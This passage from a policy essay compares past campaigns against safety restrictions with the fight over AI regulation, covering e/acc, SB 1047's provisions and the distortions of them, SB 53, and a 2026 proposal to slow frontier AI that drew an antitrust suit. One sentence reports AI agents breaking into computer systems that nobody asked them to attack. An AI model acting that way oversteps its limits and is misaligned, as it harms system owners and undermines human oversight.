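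Susan Wright's *Molecular Politics* (1994), a history of the dispute, calls biomedical research an "affected industry" and gives a chapter to the "derailing" of the bills. Wright argues that Asilomar had already set the terms of the debate by treating the issue as a technical one in which biomedical researchers should have a central role. That suited leading scientists and, later, companies. The case for a law then weakened when scientists reported that the risks looked smaller than they had feared. The law would have regulated most of the scientists who reported this.

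Their interest doesn't make them wrong, and on the main point they seem to have been right. None of the bills became law, the NIH relaxed its guidelines from 1978, and the epidemics of altered gut bacteria never happened. The FDA approved human insulin from bacteria in 1982, but this is poor evidence that Kennedy's bill would have blocked medical progress, because companies and universities developed the insulin while the NIH guidelines were in force. It shows only that the research could continue under moderate rules. In March 1977, Berg told a television interviewer that the original pause had been the right thing to do at the time, according to Distillations' *An Absolute Good?*.

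### AIDS drugs, and a law that few patients use

ACT UP, an activist group founded in 1987 by people with AIDS and their supporters, understood the rule it opposed better than most opponents of safety rules have. By law, a company had to show the FDA that a drug was safe and effective before selling it. This usually took years, and many patients did not have years to live. On 11 October 1988, protesters surrounded the agency's headquarters in Maryland and shut it down for the day. The ACT UP Oral History Project's *Seize Control of the FDA* puts their number at about 1,500, while POZ's *All in Good Time* reports 1,000 protesters and 175 arrests.

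ACT UP wanted the FDA to approve drugs faster while still requiring evidence. WETA's *In 1988, ACT UP Demonstrators Occupied the FDA Headquarters to Demand Action* (2025) quotes the group as "simply asking the FDA to do it quicker". The organisers gave protesters a handbook of more than 40 pages on drug approval, so that any of them could explain the demands, and briefed reporters beforehand. The FDA was slow partly because it had too little money and too few staff. The Nation's *AIDS Movement Seizes Control* quoted a complaint at the time that the agency lacked the means even for its existing work. A safety restriction can cause delay simply because there is too little funding for the staff needed to carry it out.

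Patients then gained faster routes to new drugs. Under the "parallel track", which ACT UP helped to design, companies could give an experimental drug to patients who were not in its trial. In 1992 the FDA adopted accelerated approval, a provisional licence based on early evidence of benefit. Activists and officials still disagree about who deserves credit for these changes. POZ reports that David Kessler, who ran the FDA from 1990, seemed to suggest at an anniversary event that the agency would eventually have approved the drugs anyway. Peter Staley, an ACT UP veteran, called this one-sided and pointed out that many of the reforms came before Kessler took over.

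Some activists later criticised what they had won. From 1989 the parallel track supplied about 16,000 people with ddI, an AIDS drug. The Treatment Action Group, founded by ACT UP veterans, wrote that the drug turned out to have only a modest benefit and in rare cases caused fatal inflammation of the pancreas. The group argued that a much larger trial could have shown this in six months instead of three years.

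The Nation's *Patient Rights Groups Are Learning the Wrong Lessons From ACT UP* reports that access to drugs was not enough to save lives, so ACT UP's activists learned trial design from statisticians and pressed for better studies. Later experience equally supports their claim that the FDA could move faster and their second thoughts about access without good evidence.

The federal Right to Try Act of 2018 used similar language for a different purpose. It lets patients with life-threatening illnesses take certain experimental drugs without the FDA's permission. A drug qualifies after the first phase of human testing if its maker is still developing it. The Congressional Research Service's *Expanded Access and Right to Try* notes that the act also limits how the FDA may use data on what happens to these patients. ACT UP, by contrast, had spent years trying to get more evidence out of early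 access.

Patients have made little use of the right to try. The Cato Institute's *Patients Have a Right To Try. Why Can't They Use It?* counts 12 drugs used under it from 2018 to 2022 and calls the record "far thinner than the rhetoric". Cato, a libertarian think tank, favours the idea, so it had no reason to understate the number. By the end of 2024 the total was 21. These figures count drugs, and the FDA does not have to publish how many patients took them.

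One likely reason is that the law freed dying patients from needing the FDA's permission, as supporters had promised, but for most of them that permission was not the main obstacle. The FDA already let very ill patients receive experimental drugs through its expanded access program. The 2018 act doesn't require companies to supply their drugs, and a company can still refuse if it has little stock or worries about bad results outside its trials.

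### Stem cells and a billion dollars in royalties

In August 2001 President George W. Bush limited federal money for research on human embryonic stem cells, which can develop into almost any type of cell. Scientists could use federal grants only for cell lines that already existed, because making new ones meant destroying embryos. The policy did not restrict privately funded research. Its purpose was moral rather than to prevent accidents, but it belongs with the other cases because its opponents relied heavily on the promise of cures.

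Supporters of stem-cell research got round the restrictions on it by going to California's voters. Proposition 71, on the ballot in November 2004, created a state agency to spend $3 billion on the research, at a total cost of about $6 billion with interest on the bonds. According to the Center for Genetics and Society, campaigners spoke of cures for Alzheimer's, Parkinson's, diabetes and cancer, and the measure passed with 59 per cent of the vote.

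Robert Klein, a property developer whose son had an incurable illness, led the campaign. Scientists, investors and celebrities joined him. In an advertisement quoted in BioEdge's *Remembering Proposition 71*, the actor Michael J. Fox, who has Parkinson's disease, told voters to "save the life of someone you love". According to the California Center for Jobs and the Economy's *Lofty promises, limited results*, the campaign claimed that nearly half of the state's families could benefit.

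Campaigners also told voters that the state would get money back. Capitol Weekly's *Stem cell's shell game?* (2005) reported that they cited a study forecasting between $537 million and $1.1 billion from royalties and licences. The measure guaranteed neither figure. The first royalty payment, $190,345.87, arrived about 14 years after the vote and was less than 0.02 per cent of the higher forecast. In 2020, when the agency's backers asked voters for another $5.5 billion, KFF Health News' *Despite Failed Promises, Stem Cell Advocates Again Want Taxpayers To Pony Up* put the total received at about $286,000.

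The FDA had also not approved any treatment that the agency had funded. The agency replied that science takes time and that it had paid for 56 clinical trials. That is a reasonable defence of the research, and the money also built laboratories, trained scientists and paid for basic research, all of which may yet lead to treatments. It does not defend the campaign, which had talked to voters about cures. The agency's own spokesman, Kevin McCormack, agreed in an interview with KQED that the advertising had overpromised.

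Critics could be careless with numbers too. BioEdge, a bioethics site hostile to the measure, called the first cheque a 0.00006 per cent return on investment. Dividing the cheque by $3 billion gives 0.006 per cent, a hundred times as much. The mistake is easy to check, and BioEdge could have made the same point with the correct figure, since the return is dismal either way.

Some of the measure's opponents supported the science. John Moorlach, a state senator, described himself to KFF Health News as "not anti-stem cell" but "anti-oversell". He was right that the campaign had promised too much. The shortage of treatments in 2020 shows that researchers had been much further from a cure than the campaign implied, though it doesn't prove that the federal limits were harmless. It is hard to judge from the record whether they delayed cures, because California's money replaced some of what Washington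 withheld and President Obama lifted the limits in 2009.

### Comparing the five

| Restriction | What set off the revolt | Who organised | Main argument | Outcome | Did later evidence support the opponents? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seat-belt interlock, 1973 | Cars that would not start | Motorists, mostly on their own, after carmakers had fought air bags | Government should not force people to buckle up | Congress barred the requirement in 1974 | On the poor design, yes. But the device raised belt use |
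| Saccharin ban, proposed 1977 | Loss of the only low-calorie sweetener | Diet-food industry, people with diabetes, dieters | The rats' dose was absurdly high | Congress suspended the ban and required a label | Yes, though for a reason not established in 1977 |
| Federal bills on recombinant DNA, 1977–78 | Local controls and the prospect of licences | Scientists and universities | The risk was small and the medical promise large | No bill passed, and the NIH guidelines stayed | Largely on the risk. The bills' effect on medicine is unknown |
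| Slow approval of AIDS drugs | Deaths while drugs waited | Patients and activists | The FDA could approve drugs faster and still ask for evidence | Parallel track and accelerated approval | Mostly, though early access produced poor evidence |
| Limits on stem-cell funding, 2001 | Loss of federal money | A patient's father, scientists, investors, celebrities | Research would bring cures and revenue | California voted $3 billion | Not on the promised cures or revenue by 2020 |

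The opponents did not get rid of all the rules in any of these cases. Drivers kept an eight-second buzzer, saccharin carried a warning for more than 20 years, and AIDS drugs still had to go through trials. The details of a compromise can matter more than the vote that produces it. Accelerated approval changed how the FDA worked, while the buzzer let Congress keep a safety rule that had almost no effect.

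The opponents could also point to particular people the restrictions hurt, such as a man with diabetes, a woman with AIDS, or a commuter stuck in her driveway. The people a seat belt or a ban would save were harder to picture, because nobody knew in advance who they were. Campaigners for cures have the same advantage when they can show a patient on camera.

The cases fit Olson's theory of group action only in part. The theory predicts Harvard's lobbying and Ford's visit to the White House. The motorists' letters are harder to explain, since each motorist had little chance of changing the law and could have left the writing to others. Perhaps they wrote partly because the interlock annoyed them every morning and a letter took little time or money. Few people will notice an annual audit of an AI developer, so a similar revolt against audits seems unlikely. A restriction that took away a chatbot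 people already used would be more like the saccharin ban.

The strength of the opponents' arguments doesn't closely match their success. ACT UP had a precise demand and won a good part of it. The Proposition 71 campaign won outright with a revenue forecast that proved far too optimistic. Saccharin's defenders succeeded years before anyone could explain why the rats had fallen ill. In each case, a refutation or vindication of the arguments would have come too late to affect the vote.

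These five cases became famous partly because the opponents won, so they can't show how often opposition succeeds. In the late 1960s regulators issued the first 19 federal car safety standards, and hardly anyone remembers a revolt against most of them. Iacocca himself told Nixon that collapsible steering columns were probably saving lives. Industry also lost its fight against limits on chemicals that damage the ozone layer.

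The selection of cases also distorts the record on risk. Gene splicing proved safer than its inventors had feared, which makes the defeat of the 1977 bills look wise. If an altered bacterium had escaped and killed thousands of people, historians would cite the same defeat as a warning against listening to an industry that hoped to sell cures. A fair estimate of how often opponents win, and how often they are right, would have to start with every restriction proposed in a given period, including those that passed without opposition.

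## Texts and documents: from effective accelerationism to the veto of SB 1047

Effective accelerationism began as a joke at the expense of effective altruism (EA), a movement that tries to do the most good it can and treats AI as one of the gravest dangers to humanity. Know Your Meme traces the name to Twitter posts by a handful of pseudonymous users on 31 May and 1 June 2022. One of them, Beff Jezos, later admitted his announcement was something of a "shitpost", according to *Tech Strikes Back* in The New Atlantis. Two years after those posts, firms run by two of effective accelerationism's best-known admirers, the investor Marc Andreessen and Garry Tan of the start-up accelerator Y Combinator, were fighting SB 1047, an AI safety bill in California.

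The movement's early texts and every version of the bill are public, so anyone can check what the opponents said, when they said it, and whether it was true of the bill at the time.

### The founders' argument

Beff Jezos and bayeslord (2022), both founders of the movement, set out its reasoning that July in *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*. They start from physics, claiming that matter tends to organise itself to capture and disperse energy, and that life does this well and intelligent life does it better. They consider capitalism a kind of intelligence because it sends resources wherever they are useful. They then borrow a theorem from the biologist Ronald Fisher. In their version, a population's average fitness rises faster when fitness varies more among its members, so they argue that regulation slows progress by suppressing variety.

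If ten laboratories try ten designs, customers can drop nine and rivals can copy the best. If a regulator makes all ten use the same design, they have no alternatives to choose from. This is a fair argument for variety in ordinary products, where a bad design mostly hurts its maker and its customers. But safety restrictions aim to prevent accidents that would hurt people who never bought the product, perhaps many of them, and Fisher's theorem does not address such accidents.

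The founders also want people to follow the "will of the universe". This argument is weaker, because the existence of a physical tendency doesn't mean people should follow it. One reader replied to the post with a story about a doctor who won't treat a woman's cancer because her decaying body will nourish the ecosystem.

Their better argument is that regulators see only part of a complicated system and work from simple models of it, and that a mistake they make spreads through the whole system. Economists have long made a similar case against central planning. This argument counts heavily against a rule that prescribes how to build an AI model, but much less against requiring developers to write and publish their own safety plans.

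The founders wrote little else at this length, and one of them thought this had helped. In a Twitter conversation on 3 March 2023, transcribed in diyhpl.us' *twitter spaces bayeslord v. pmarca* (2023), bayeslord said they had been too busy to write "50,000 word lesswrong rebuttals" (LessWrong is a forum popular with people who worry about AI). They put out a few principles and left the details vague, which gave critics less to attack, and the idea spread quickly.

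### From a leaked model to the Manifesto

Andreessen took part in the same conversation under his Twitter name, pmarca. He called himself an "un-ironic accelerationist" and said that society's main problem since the 1970s had been stagnation, which had greatly harmed human welfare. Someone had just leaked the weights of LLaMA, a language model that Meta had shared only with selected researchers. Another speaker called the leak "amazing" and wanted more like it. The group also discussed proposals to license large training runs and regulate the chips used for them, which bayeslord considered a massive risk.

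Later that month the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with catastrophic risks, published its pause letter. It asked AI laboratories to stop developing anything more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for at least six months, and asked governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories wouldn't stop. More than a thousand people signed at first. The New Atlantis reports that accelerationists found it strange and disheartening to see technologists so timid about their own work. Elon Musk signed the letter weeks after Jezos had praised him for wanting to accelerate. In May the leaders of OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind signed a shorter statement about the risk of extinction from AI.

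Andreessen (2023) answered in June with a long essay, *Why AI Will Save the World*. He told an interviewer that he wrote it because a "hysterical freakout" had reached Washington (Shin, 2023, *VC billionaire Marc Andreessen says he wrote 'Why AI will save the world'*). In the essay, he sorts the supporters of AI regulation into Yandle's Baptists and bootleggers. He also calls people who fear AI a "cult" and points out that their donors had included Sam Bankman-Fried, the disgraced cryptocurrency executive, in a passage that Silicon Republic quotes in *A16z's Marc Andreessen speaks out against AI doomer cults*.

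Yandle's labels may well fit some of these people, but neither the labels nor Bankman-Fried's donations have any bearing on whether AI is dangerous.

The "Techno-Optimist Manifesto" followed on 16 October. It is about 5,200 words long and repeats "We believe" 113 times, according to Fortune (2023). 404 Media's *Marc Andreessen Manifesto Says AI Regulation "Is a Form of Murder"* reproduces the manifesto's list of enemies, which Andreessen described as bad ideas rather than bad people. The list includes "existential risk", the precautionary principle, "tech ethics", "trust and safety", sustainability and "risk management".

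The Manifesto's best-known passage holds that any slowing of AI will cost lives, and that letting people die whom AI could have saved is "a form of murder". Suppose that a rule delays an AI-designed drug by six months, and that the drug will save 10,000 people a year. The rule then costs 5,000 lives, and a legislator would need a very good reason to vote for it. (Whether real restrictions cause delays like this is a matter for evidence.)

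Calling it murder adds nothing to that calculation. Murder requires intent, and by Andreessen's standard a developer would also be a murderer if it skipped six months of testing that would have stopped its model from helping a terrorist kill 5,000 people. To know which to worry about more, we have to estimate how many people would die from delay and how many from skipped testing.

404 Media objected that Andreessen was attacking a straw man, because most people who want rules for AI like technology well enough and want a say in how companies use it. Axios' *Marc Andreessen's AI manifesto hurts his own cause* (2023) treated him as a serious thinker but argued that he went too far near the end of the essay. The essay does not seem to have reduced his access much. According to Axios' *Civilization depends on more AI, Marc Andreessen says* (2023), Chuck Schumer, the Senate majority leader, listened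 to him, and he was due at Schumer's forum on AI eight days later.

That November, OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, and took him back within a week. Citation Needed's *Effective obfuscation* dates the movement's arrival in the mainstream to this episode. Many people saw it as a fight between cautious directors with ties to EA and colleagues who wanted to move faster. In its announcement, the board accused Altman of a lack of candour and didn't mention safety, so the affair is poor evidence for what either camp believed. But it introduced e/acc to millions of people as one of the two sides in the story. A few weeks later, Forbes revealed that Beff Jezos was Guillaume Verdon, a physicist.

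### Did safety advocates provoke the opposition?

Some people who worry about AI think their own side caused much of the opposition. Richard Ngo, an AI researcher with friends in both camps, argued in an online discussion in 2024 that safety advocates' attacks on open-source models had helped turn e/acc from a crowd of anonymous Twitter users into a political force, and might even have been the biggest single cause. In this debate, an open-source model is one whose weights anyone can download and modify.

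Ngo noticed accelerationists using a version of a libertarian flag to dare the government to come and take their chips. He also knew serious libertarians who had no taste for internet jokes but moved towards accelerationism because they opposed SB 1047. He pointed out that Silicon Valley had quarrelled with Democrats for a decade before organising against them, so a disagreement does not become a political fight on its own.

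Others in the discussion replied that a movement for the fastest possible progress was bound to clash with people who wanted to slow it down. Someone would eventually have proposed a restriction, and the accelerationists would have organised then. They also argued that safety advocates could not have kept everyone quiet about open-source models, since Geoffrey Hinton, one of the field's most famous scientists, had compared releasing them to handing out nuclear weapons. When one participant asked for evidence, Ngo said he could think of none that others could easily check.

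The dates rule out the simplest form of the theory, that attacks on open-source models created the movement's hostility to safety. The *Notes* of July 2022 already complain about over-regulation and about "anti-AGI factions of EA" (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI that can do most of what people can). They don't mention open-source models. By early March 2023, before the pause letter appeared, the founders were celebrating the LLaMA leak and dreading controls on chips. The letter was also an odd way to attack open-source AI, since its signatories included Emad Mostaque, the founder of Stability AI, which gave away its image generator.

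Ngo's actual claim was about the movement's later growth, and it fits the dates better. SB 1047 appeared in February 2024, and large investors campaigned against it that summer. But the flags were about chips, and the bill applied to closed models as well as open ones. His examples therefore support the broader idea that concrete proposals provoke organised opposition, as Meyer and Staggenborg's theory of countermovements also predicts. To show that restrictions on open-source models were the cause, someone would have to find a similar proposal that did not restrict them and see whether it met less resistance.

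The accelerationists also provoked their opponents. In a March 2023 conversation quoted in The New Atlantis, the musician Grimes told the founders of e/acc that they were "freaking people out" and making staff at non-profits agitate for government regulation.

Ngo also suggested that safety advocates design proposals to leave about a fifth of the danger uncovered, because covering the last fifth provokes far more resistance than the added safety justifies. California's legislators tried something similar when they narrowed SB 1047 to meet objections.

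### What SB 1047 required

Senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047 on 7 February 2024. According to LegiScan's *Bill Texts*, the legislature amended it ten times between 20 March and 22 August, so a statement about the bill that was true in May could be wrong by September.

The version of SB 1047 that the legislature passed applied to models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations at a cost of over $100 million. It also applied to companies that spent more than $10 million fine-tuning (further training) such a model. Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California's AI safety bill* (2024) describes the harms the bill was meant to prevent, such as mass casualties from a weapon of mass destruction, or a cyberattack on critical infrastructure that does more than $500 million in damage.

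The bill required developers of these models to write and follow a safety and security protocol. The protocol had to explain how they would test a model, prevent its theft and guard against its dangerous capabilities, but the developers chose the details. They also had to publish a redacted copy, hire an outside auditor every year, and be able to shut down every copy of the model under their control. According to AGORA, they had 72 hours to report a safety incident. The bill also protected whistleblowers and planned a public computing cluster for start-ups and academics.

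SB 1047 would have judged developers by whether they had taken reasonable care, a standard that courts already apply to people who carelessly injure others. Brookings, which sympathised with the bill, concluded that it largely clarified existing law and did not create potentially burdensome new standards. That conclusion is too generous, because existing law did not require developers to hire an auditor every year or build a shutdown system. Brookings also did not estimate what these requirements would cost. The costs may well have been small for a company that could spend $100 million on one model, but the bill's supporters, too, should have given the public an estimate.

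### Guarantees, jail, start-ups and open source

Opponents said that SB 1047 would require developers to "prove" or "guarantee" that no possible use of a model could cause a catastrophe. In a letter, researchers at the California Institute of Technology correctly called this "virtually impossible", but they misstated the rule. When the letter was published, the bill required "reasonable assurance", which it defined as something short of "full certainty or practical certainty".

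Developers could fairly have made a milder complaint, that it was unclear how much assurance would satisfy a court. Researchers still can't reliably discover everything a large model can do, and the industry is still working out how to test one. In August the legislature changed "reasonable assurance" to "reasonable care". Brookings expected the new standard to demand less of developers but to be more predictable, because judges have applied it for centuries.

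Y Combinator promoted the claim that developers could go to jail "simply for failing to anticipate misuse of their software". One critic described a new state office with "police powers" to lock people up for the "thoughtcrime" of AI research. These claims grew out of a provision that would have required developers to submit certain statements to the state under penalty of perjury, which is a crime.

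In California, however, a person commits perjury only by wilfully stating something they know is false. The claim about jail misstated the rule by leaving out this requirement. A developer would not have committed perjury by honestly but wrongly predicting that nobody could use its model to make a weapon, though it might have if it made that prediction while hiding its own tests that showed the opposite.

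Some critics made the better point that an ambitious prosecutor might bring weak perjury cases to harass a company. Brookings acknowledged this but noted that prosecutors rarely charge anyone with perjury because they have to prove what the person knew. The legislature replaced the criminal penalty with California's ordinary civil liability for lying in documents submitted to the government. This removed the argument about jail from the dispute but probably had little other effect.

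Perhaps the most widespread claim was that the bill would burden start-ups. Fei-Fei Li, a well-known AI scientist at Stanford, wrote that it would hurt "budding coders and entrepreneurs" by making them predict every use of their models. The bill would have placed no such duty on a coder who never spent $100 million training a model or $10 million altering someone else's.

Earlier drafts were more open to this criticism. The first version defined the models it covered by computing power alone, and computing gets cheaper. If the price halved every two years, a training run that cost $100 million in 2024 would cost $12.5 million in 2030, which a well-funded start-up could afford. The legislature responded by adding the cost of training to the definition, so that a model that was cheap to train would not be covered, however much computing power it used.

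Andreessen Horowitz, Andreessen's investment firm, claimed that the bill covered fine-tuning "regardless of training costs". Brookings attributes this to a misreading of the word "developer". But the $10 million minimum for fine-tuning only entered the bill in August, so the firm's claim was more justified earlier in the summer than Brookings allows.

The law could also hurt start-ups it didn't apply to. Many build their products on open models that large companies give away, and if the law made those companies stop releasing them, the start-ups would have to pay for a model or do without. This is the strongest form of the argument, and it depends on how the bill would have affected open source.

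Li argued that the shutdown requirement would kill open-source AI, because developers can't switch off a model that others have already downloaded. The bill was ambiguous on this point when Li came out against it. An amendment of 20 June had said that the duty applied to versions of a model "controlled by a developer", including unmodified copies, but it still required developers to be able to shut down "a covered model" without saying who had to control it. The final amendments added the missing words, so the requirement clearly excluded copies outside the developer's control.

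Even so, the bill would have made it riskier to release some open models. Brookings notes that a determined person can strip the safeguards from a leading open model in 45 minutes for less than $2.50. A jury might therefore decide that a company had not taken reasonable care if it released a model that could help build a weapon and relied on those safeguards alone. A company with a harmless model would have faced much less legal risk. The final text would have discouraged companies from giving away their most dangerous models, which many supporters would have called its purpose, but the claim that it would end open source was false.

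### The better objections

Many critics wanted the state to regulate how people use AI rather than the models themselves, because the same model can write a wedding speech or help plan a cyberattack, and its developer has little control over which. Regulating uses would also spare harmless ones like the wedding speech, whereas SB 1047 would have put duties on developers however their models were used.

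A rule against using AI to attack a power station won't deter someone who is already willing to attack one. The developer can at least test the model and add safeguards before the attacker gets it, and there are few enough developers for a state to track. Rules about uses seem better suited to hiring software or medical advice, where the user is a company that wants to stay within the law. For the harms in SB 1047, the case for regulating developers is stronger, though it means they pay for precautions against other people's crimes.

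The early drafts also handled modified models badly. Under the 16 May version, anyone could alter another company's model without taking over responsibility for it. If a firm had spent $30 million retraining a model that Meta released and made it far better at designing viruses, Meta would have remained responsible, though it had neither trained the model to do this nor tested the modified version. Brookings counts this among the bill's real problems. Under the final version, a firm that spent more than $10 million on fine-tuning would have taken on the duties itself.

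Another serious objection was that California should leave the matter to the federal government. Biological weapons and attacks on power grids are national dangers, federal agencies know more about them than any state does, and companies would prefer one law to fifty. But Congress had passed no such law in 2024 and showed little sign of doing so. If it did, it could override California's. These are good reasons to prefer a federal law, but they don't mean a state should do nothing until Congress acts.

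Jezos made an argument in 2023 that favours letting states set their own AI rules. He praised American states for trying different policies during the Covid pandemic, which he thought had helped the country find a good compromise faster than China did with its single national policy. The single federal framework that Leading the Future now wants would end that kind of experiment.

### Who changed the bill

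The clearest evidence of influence on SB 1047 involves Anthropic, which presents itself as unusually concerned about safety. Earlier versions let California's attorney general sue a developer for negligent safety practices before anyone was hurt. Anthropic asked the legislature to change this, and under the final bill the attorney general had to wait until grave harm had happened or was imminent. Brookings considers this the most significant amendment and says it greatly weakened the bill. The match between Anthropic's specific request and the final text is about as strong as evidence of influence gets in public documents.

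The influence of the false claims is harder to establish. Brookings thinks that the talk of guarantees "likely played a role" in the removal of "reasonable assurance", and the letter from Caltech did come before that change. But a legislator who never believed the letter might still have preferred a standard that judges knew well. The change from criminal to civil penalties is ambiguous in the same way. It addressed both Y Combinator's false claim and the reasonable fear of an overzealous prosecutor, so the amendment alone doesn't show which of them persuaded legislators.

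The safety side's warnings also reached legislators. *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), an analysis that the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection prepared for a June hearing, opens with a statement by current and former employees of AI companies warning of risks up to and including human extinction. Any member who read the first page would have seen it. It is unclear whether the statement changed any votes, and neither the analysis nor the amendments record the phone calls and private meetings in which lobbyists do much of their work.

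The votes show that the concessions did not win the opponents over. The Senate passed the bill in May by 32 votes to 1. It had to vote again in August on the weaker version, which it passed by 30 to 9, according to *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*. The Assembly had passed that version the day before by 48 to 16. More senators opposed the milder bill, presumably because the campaign had attracted attention over the summer. This doesn't refute Ngo's advice, which was to make modest proposals from the start, not concessions after a fight had begun. But legislators should expect less from concessions meant to placate a campaign that is already under way.

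### The veto

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024. In his veto message, he argued that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models, although smaller, specialised ones might prove just as dangerous, and so could give the public a false sense of security. The law firm Foley highlighted this concern about coverage. Newsom also objected that the bill ignored whether a model was used in risky settings or for important decisions, and that it imposed strict standards on even the simplest functions of a large system.

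Opponents had told the public that the bill would crush small developers, but Newsom made nearly the opposite complaint, that it left them out. He didn't say that developers would go to jail or have to guarantee safety. He also didn't accept that California should leave the matter to Washington. He wrote that a California-only law might well be justified, especially if Congress did nothing, as long as it rested on evidence.

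The campaign and the governor agreed on one point, that the state should look at how people use AI. This was one of the opponents' better arguments, but its presence in the veto message does not show that it persuaded Newsom or that the false claims failed. A veto message is a public justification, and a governor has every reason to choose arguments that will stand up to scrutiny. Newsom may have cared more about the investors who disliked the bill, or about an industry that pays a great deal of tax in California. The false claims may also have mattered indirectly, if they made the bill so controversial that a veto became the safe choice. The public record is consistent with all of these explanations.

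Newsom's argument about small models is not a strong reason for a veto. If small models are dangerous too, a law that covers only large ones still reduces some of the danger, just as a lorry safety law does some good even if it leaves out cars. The false sense of security he warned of would do harm if it made people careless, but he gave no evidence that it would.

### The expert report and SB 53

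Newsom asked a group of experts to advise the state on what to do instead. Fei-Fei Li, one of the bill's most prominent opponents, led the group with two others. The group's June 2025 report favoured more openness from developers, independent evaluation of models, whistleblower protection and a system for reporting harmful incidents. Much of this had been in SB 1047. At least some of the bill's critics had evidently objected to its particular terms and were willing to support other rules.

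Wiener drew on the report for SB 53, which Newsom signed on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after the veto.

| | SB 1047 as passed | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Over 10^26 operations and $100 million in training costs | Over 10^26 operations, with heavier duties for companies above $500 million in revenue |
| Damage that counts as a catastrophe | $500 million | $1 billion |
| Published safety plan | Yes, with a duty to take reasonable care | Yes |
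| Outside audit | Every year | None |
| Ability to shut a model down | Required for copies the developer controls | Not required |
| Time to report an incident | 72 hours | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
| When the state can penalise poor safety practice | After grave harm, or when it is imminent | When a large developer breaks its own plan |

SB 53 is milder than the final SB 1047 in most respects, but it lets the state fine a large developer for ignoring its own plan even if no one has been hurt. Anthropic's amendment had removed most of that power from SB 1047.

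SB 53 also selects models by size, which was Newsom's main complaint about SB 1047, even though the legislature conceded his point in its findings. The experts may have changed his mind, or size may have bothered him less than SB 1047's audits and duty of reasonable care, which SB 53 left out. Illinois adopted the annual audit requirement in SB 315 in July 2026.

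## A case observed as it happened: the reaction to the 2026 calls for a slowdown

A legislator proposed SB 1047, and the leading developers reacted to it. In 2026 the heads of several leading developers themselves asked for restrictions, and the opposition came from their suppliers, their smaller rivals, some of their customers and the President.

### July to November 2026

In July, employees of frontier AI companies who wanted the option of a slowdown published an open letter. By 29 July, more than 1,000 people had signed it, including Amodei, executives at Meta and researchers at OpenAI, according to CBS News' *Workers at leading AI companies call for a slowdown in AI development*. That summer, AI agents from more than one company broke into computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack.

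On Saturday 12 September Amodei published his first essay, which proposed a three-step plan. Frontier companies would give independent evaluators roughly the access that employees have. Companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits to the pace of progress. Democratic governments would then try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones, above all China. Anthropic committed only to the first step. Amodei thought a slowdown would have made little sense in 2023, because the models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about the dangers. He now expected that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk if companies spent it on safety.

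Altman, Elon Musk of SpaceXAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind endorsed the essay that day. In his post, reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google And SpaceXAI Sued Over Alleged Deal* (2026), Altman agreed on the need to "pace the frontier" and promised that OpenAI would admit evaluators too, but he did not commit to any particular speed.

The opposition formed within days. Asianet Newsable (2026) reported that several large AI stocks fell by 4 to 8 per cent. President Trump called the idea that AI could destroy the world a "Hoax". Four subscribers to AI products filed their antitrust suit on 18 September.

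In his second essay, on 30 November, Amodei called for a law requiring developers to assess the risks of each new frontier model before training it or using it internally, submit to outside testing, and admit evaluators. They would also have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to help build its successors. A government agency could block models whose safeguards were inadequate for their capabilities. La Nación's *Dario Amodei, de Anthropic, vuelve a proponer frenar el ritmo* reports that Anthropic had already adopted a 14-day waiting period as an experiment.

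### Who objected, and why

Asianet Newsable and NPR reported most of these objections in September.

| Opponents or sceptics | What they have at stake | Main argument |
|---|---|---|
| Chip and infrastructure firms (Nvidia, Broadcom) | Sales to AI developers | AI should keep advancing, and demand for computing will stay strong |
| Security firms (CrowdStrike, Palo Alto Networks) | Customers who fear AI attacks | Dangerous models already exist, and joint limits would bring fragmented rules |
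| Smaller AI companies (Cohere, Perplexity) | Their chance to catch up | A slowdown would protect the leaders |
| Open-source developers (Institute of Foundation Models) | The same, with less revenue to fall back on | A freeze would preserve the leaders' head start |
| President Trump | America's lead, and his own political standing | China would catch up, and the danger is a hoax |
| Four subscribers | Improvements to products they pay for | Rivals may not agree to compete less |

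Several of these people accept some safety restrictions. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, told Trump in a call to the All-In Summit that a slowdown would not happen, but two days later said companies must pause unsafe products until they know how to control them. The two statements are compatible if each company decides for itself when to stop. Jack Dorsey, head of the payments company Block, supported independent evaluations but opposed limits that the leading laboratories negotiate among themselves.

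The financial stakes are also unclear. Hock Tan, Broadcom's chief executive, said the debate had not changed his forecast, because customers will need chips to run finished models as well as to train new ones. If he is right, chip firms have little to fear from slower training. Investors seem to have been less sure, since Broadcom's shares fell 4.8 per cent that Monday. CrowdStrike's rose nearly 14 per cent. Its chief executive, George Kurtz, argued that the genie was already "out of the bottle". That is a good reason to buy protection against today's models, but it does not show that stronger ones would add no danger.

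Gene Munster, an investor, expected little to come of the proposal. He compared it to slowing from 200 miles an hour to 195, and cited the prisoner's dilemma, in which each party does better by racing whatever the others do, though all would prefer a slower race. The employees who signed the July letter had described the same pressure but concluded that governments should help companies slow down together.

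### The antitrust suit

American antitrust law generally lets a company slow its own work but not agree with its rivals to do so. Huamani (2026) reports in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* that the subscribers do not object to each company slowing down alone for safety's sake, or to companies asking the government for rules or an antitrust exemption. They object to a private agreement, which they call a "shortcut".

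They therefore have to show that an agreement existed. They cite the endorsements of 12 September and the July letter, whose signatories mentioned "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" development. The letter is odd evidence of an agreement, since it explains why nobody had slowed. The public endorsements show that executives held the same opinion, not that they had made a deal, and Altman's one specific promise was about evaluators.

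Other statements help the subscribers more. Amodei's essay acknowledged the antitrust problem and asked the government for an exception, while Altman replied that OpenAI need not wait for one, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Google face antitrust lawsuit*. *Tech leaders take opposing positions on AI slowdown* (Gonzalez, 2026) reports that Altman also said OpenAI was collaborating with Anthropic and Google. The subject of that collaboration matters a great deal, because agreeing to delay a training run might slow the companies' products, while agreeing to share test results wouldn't.

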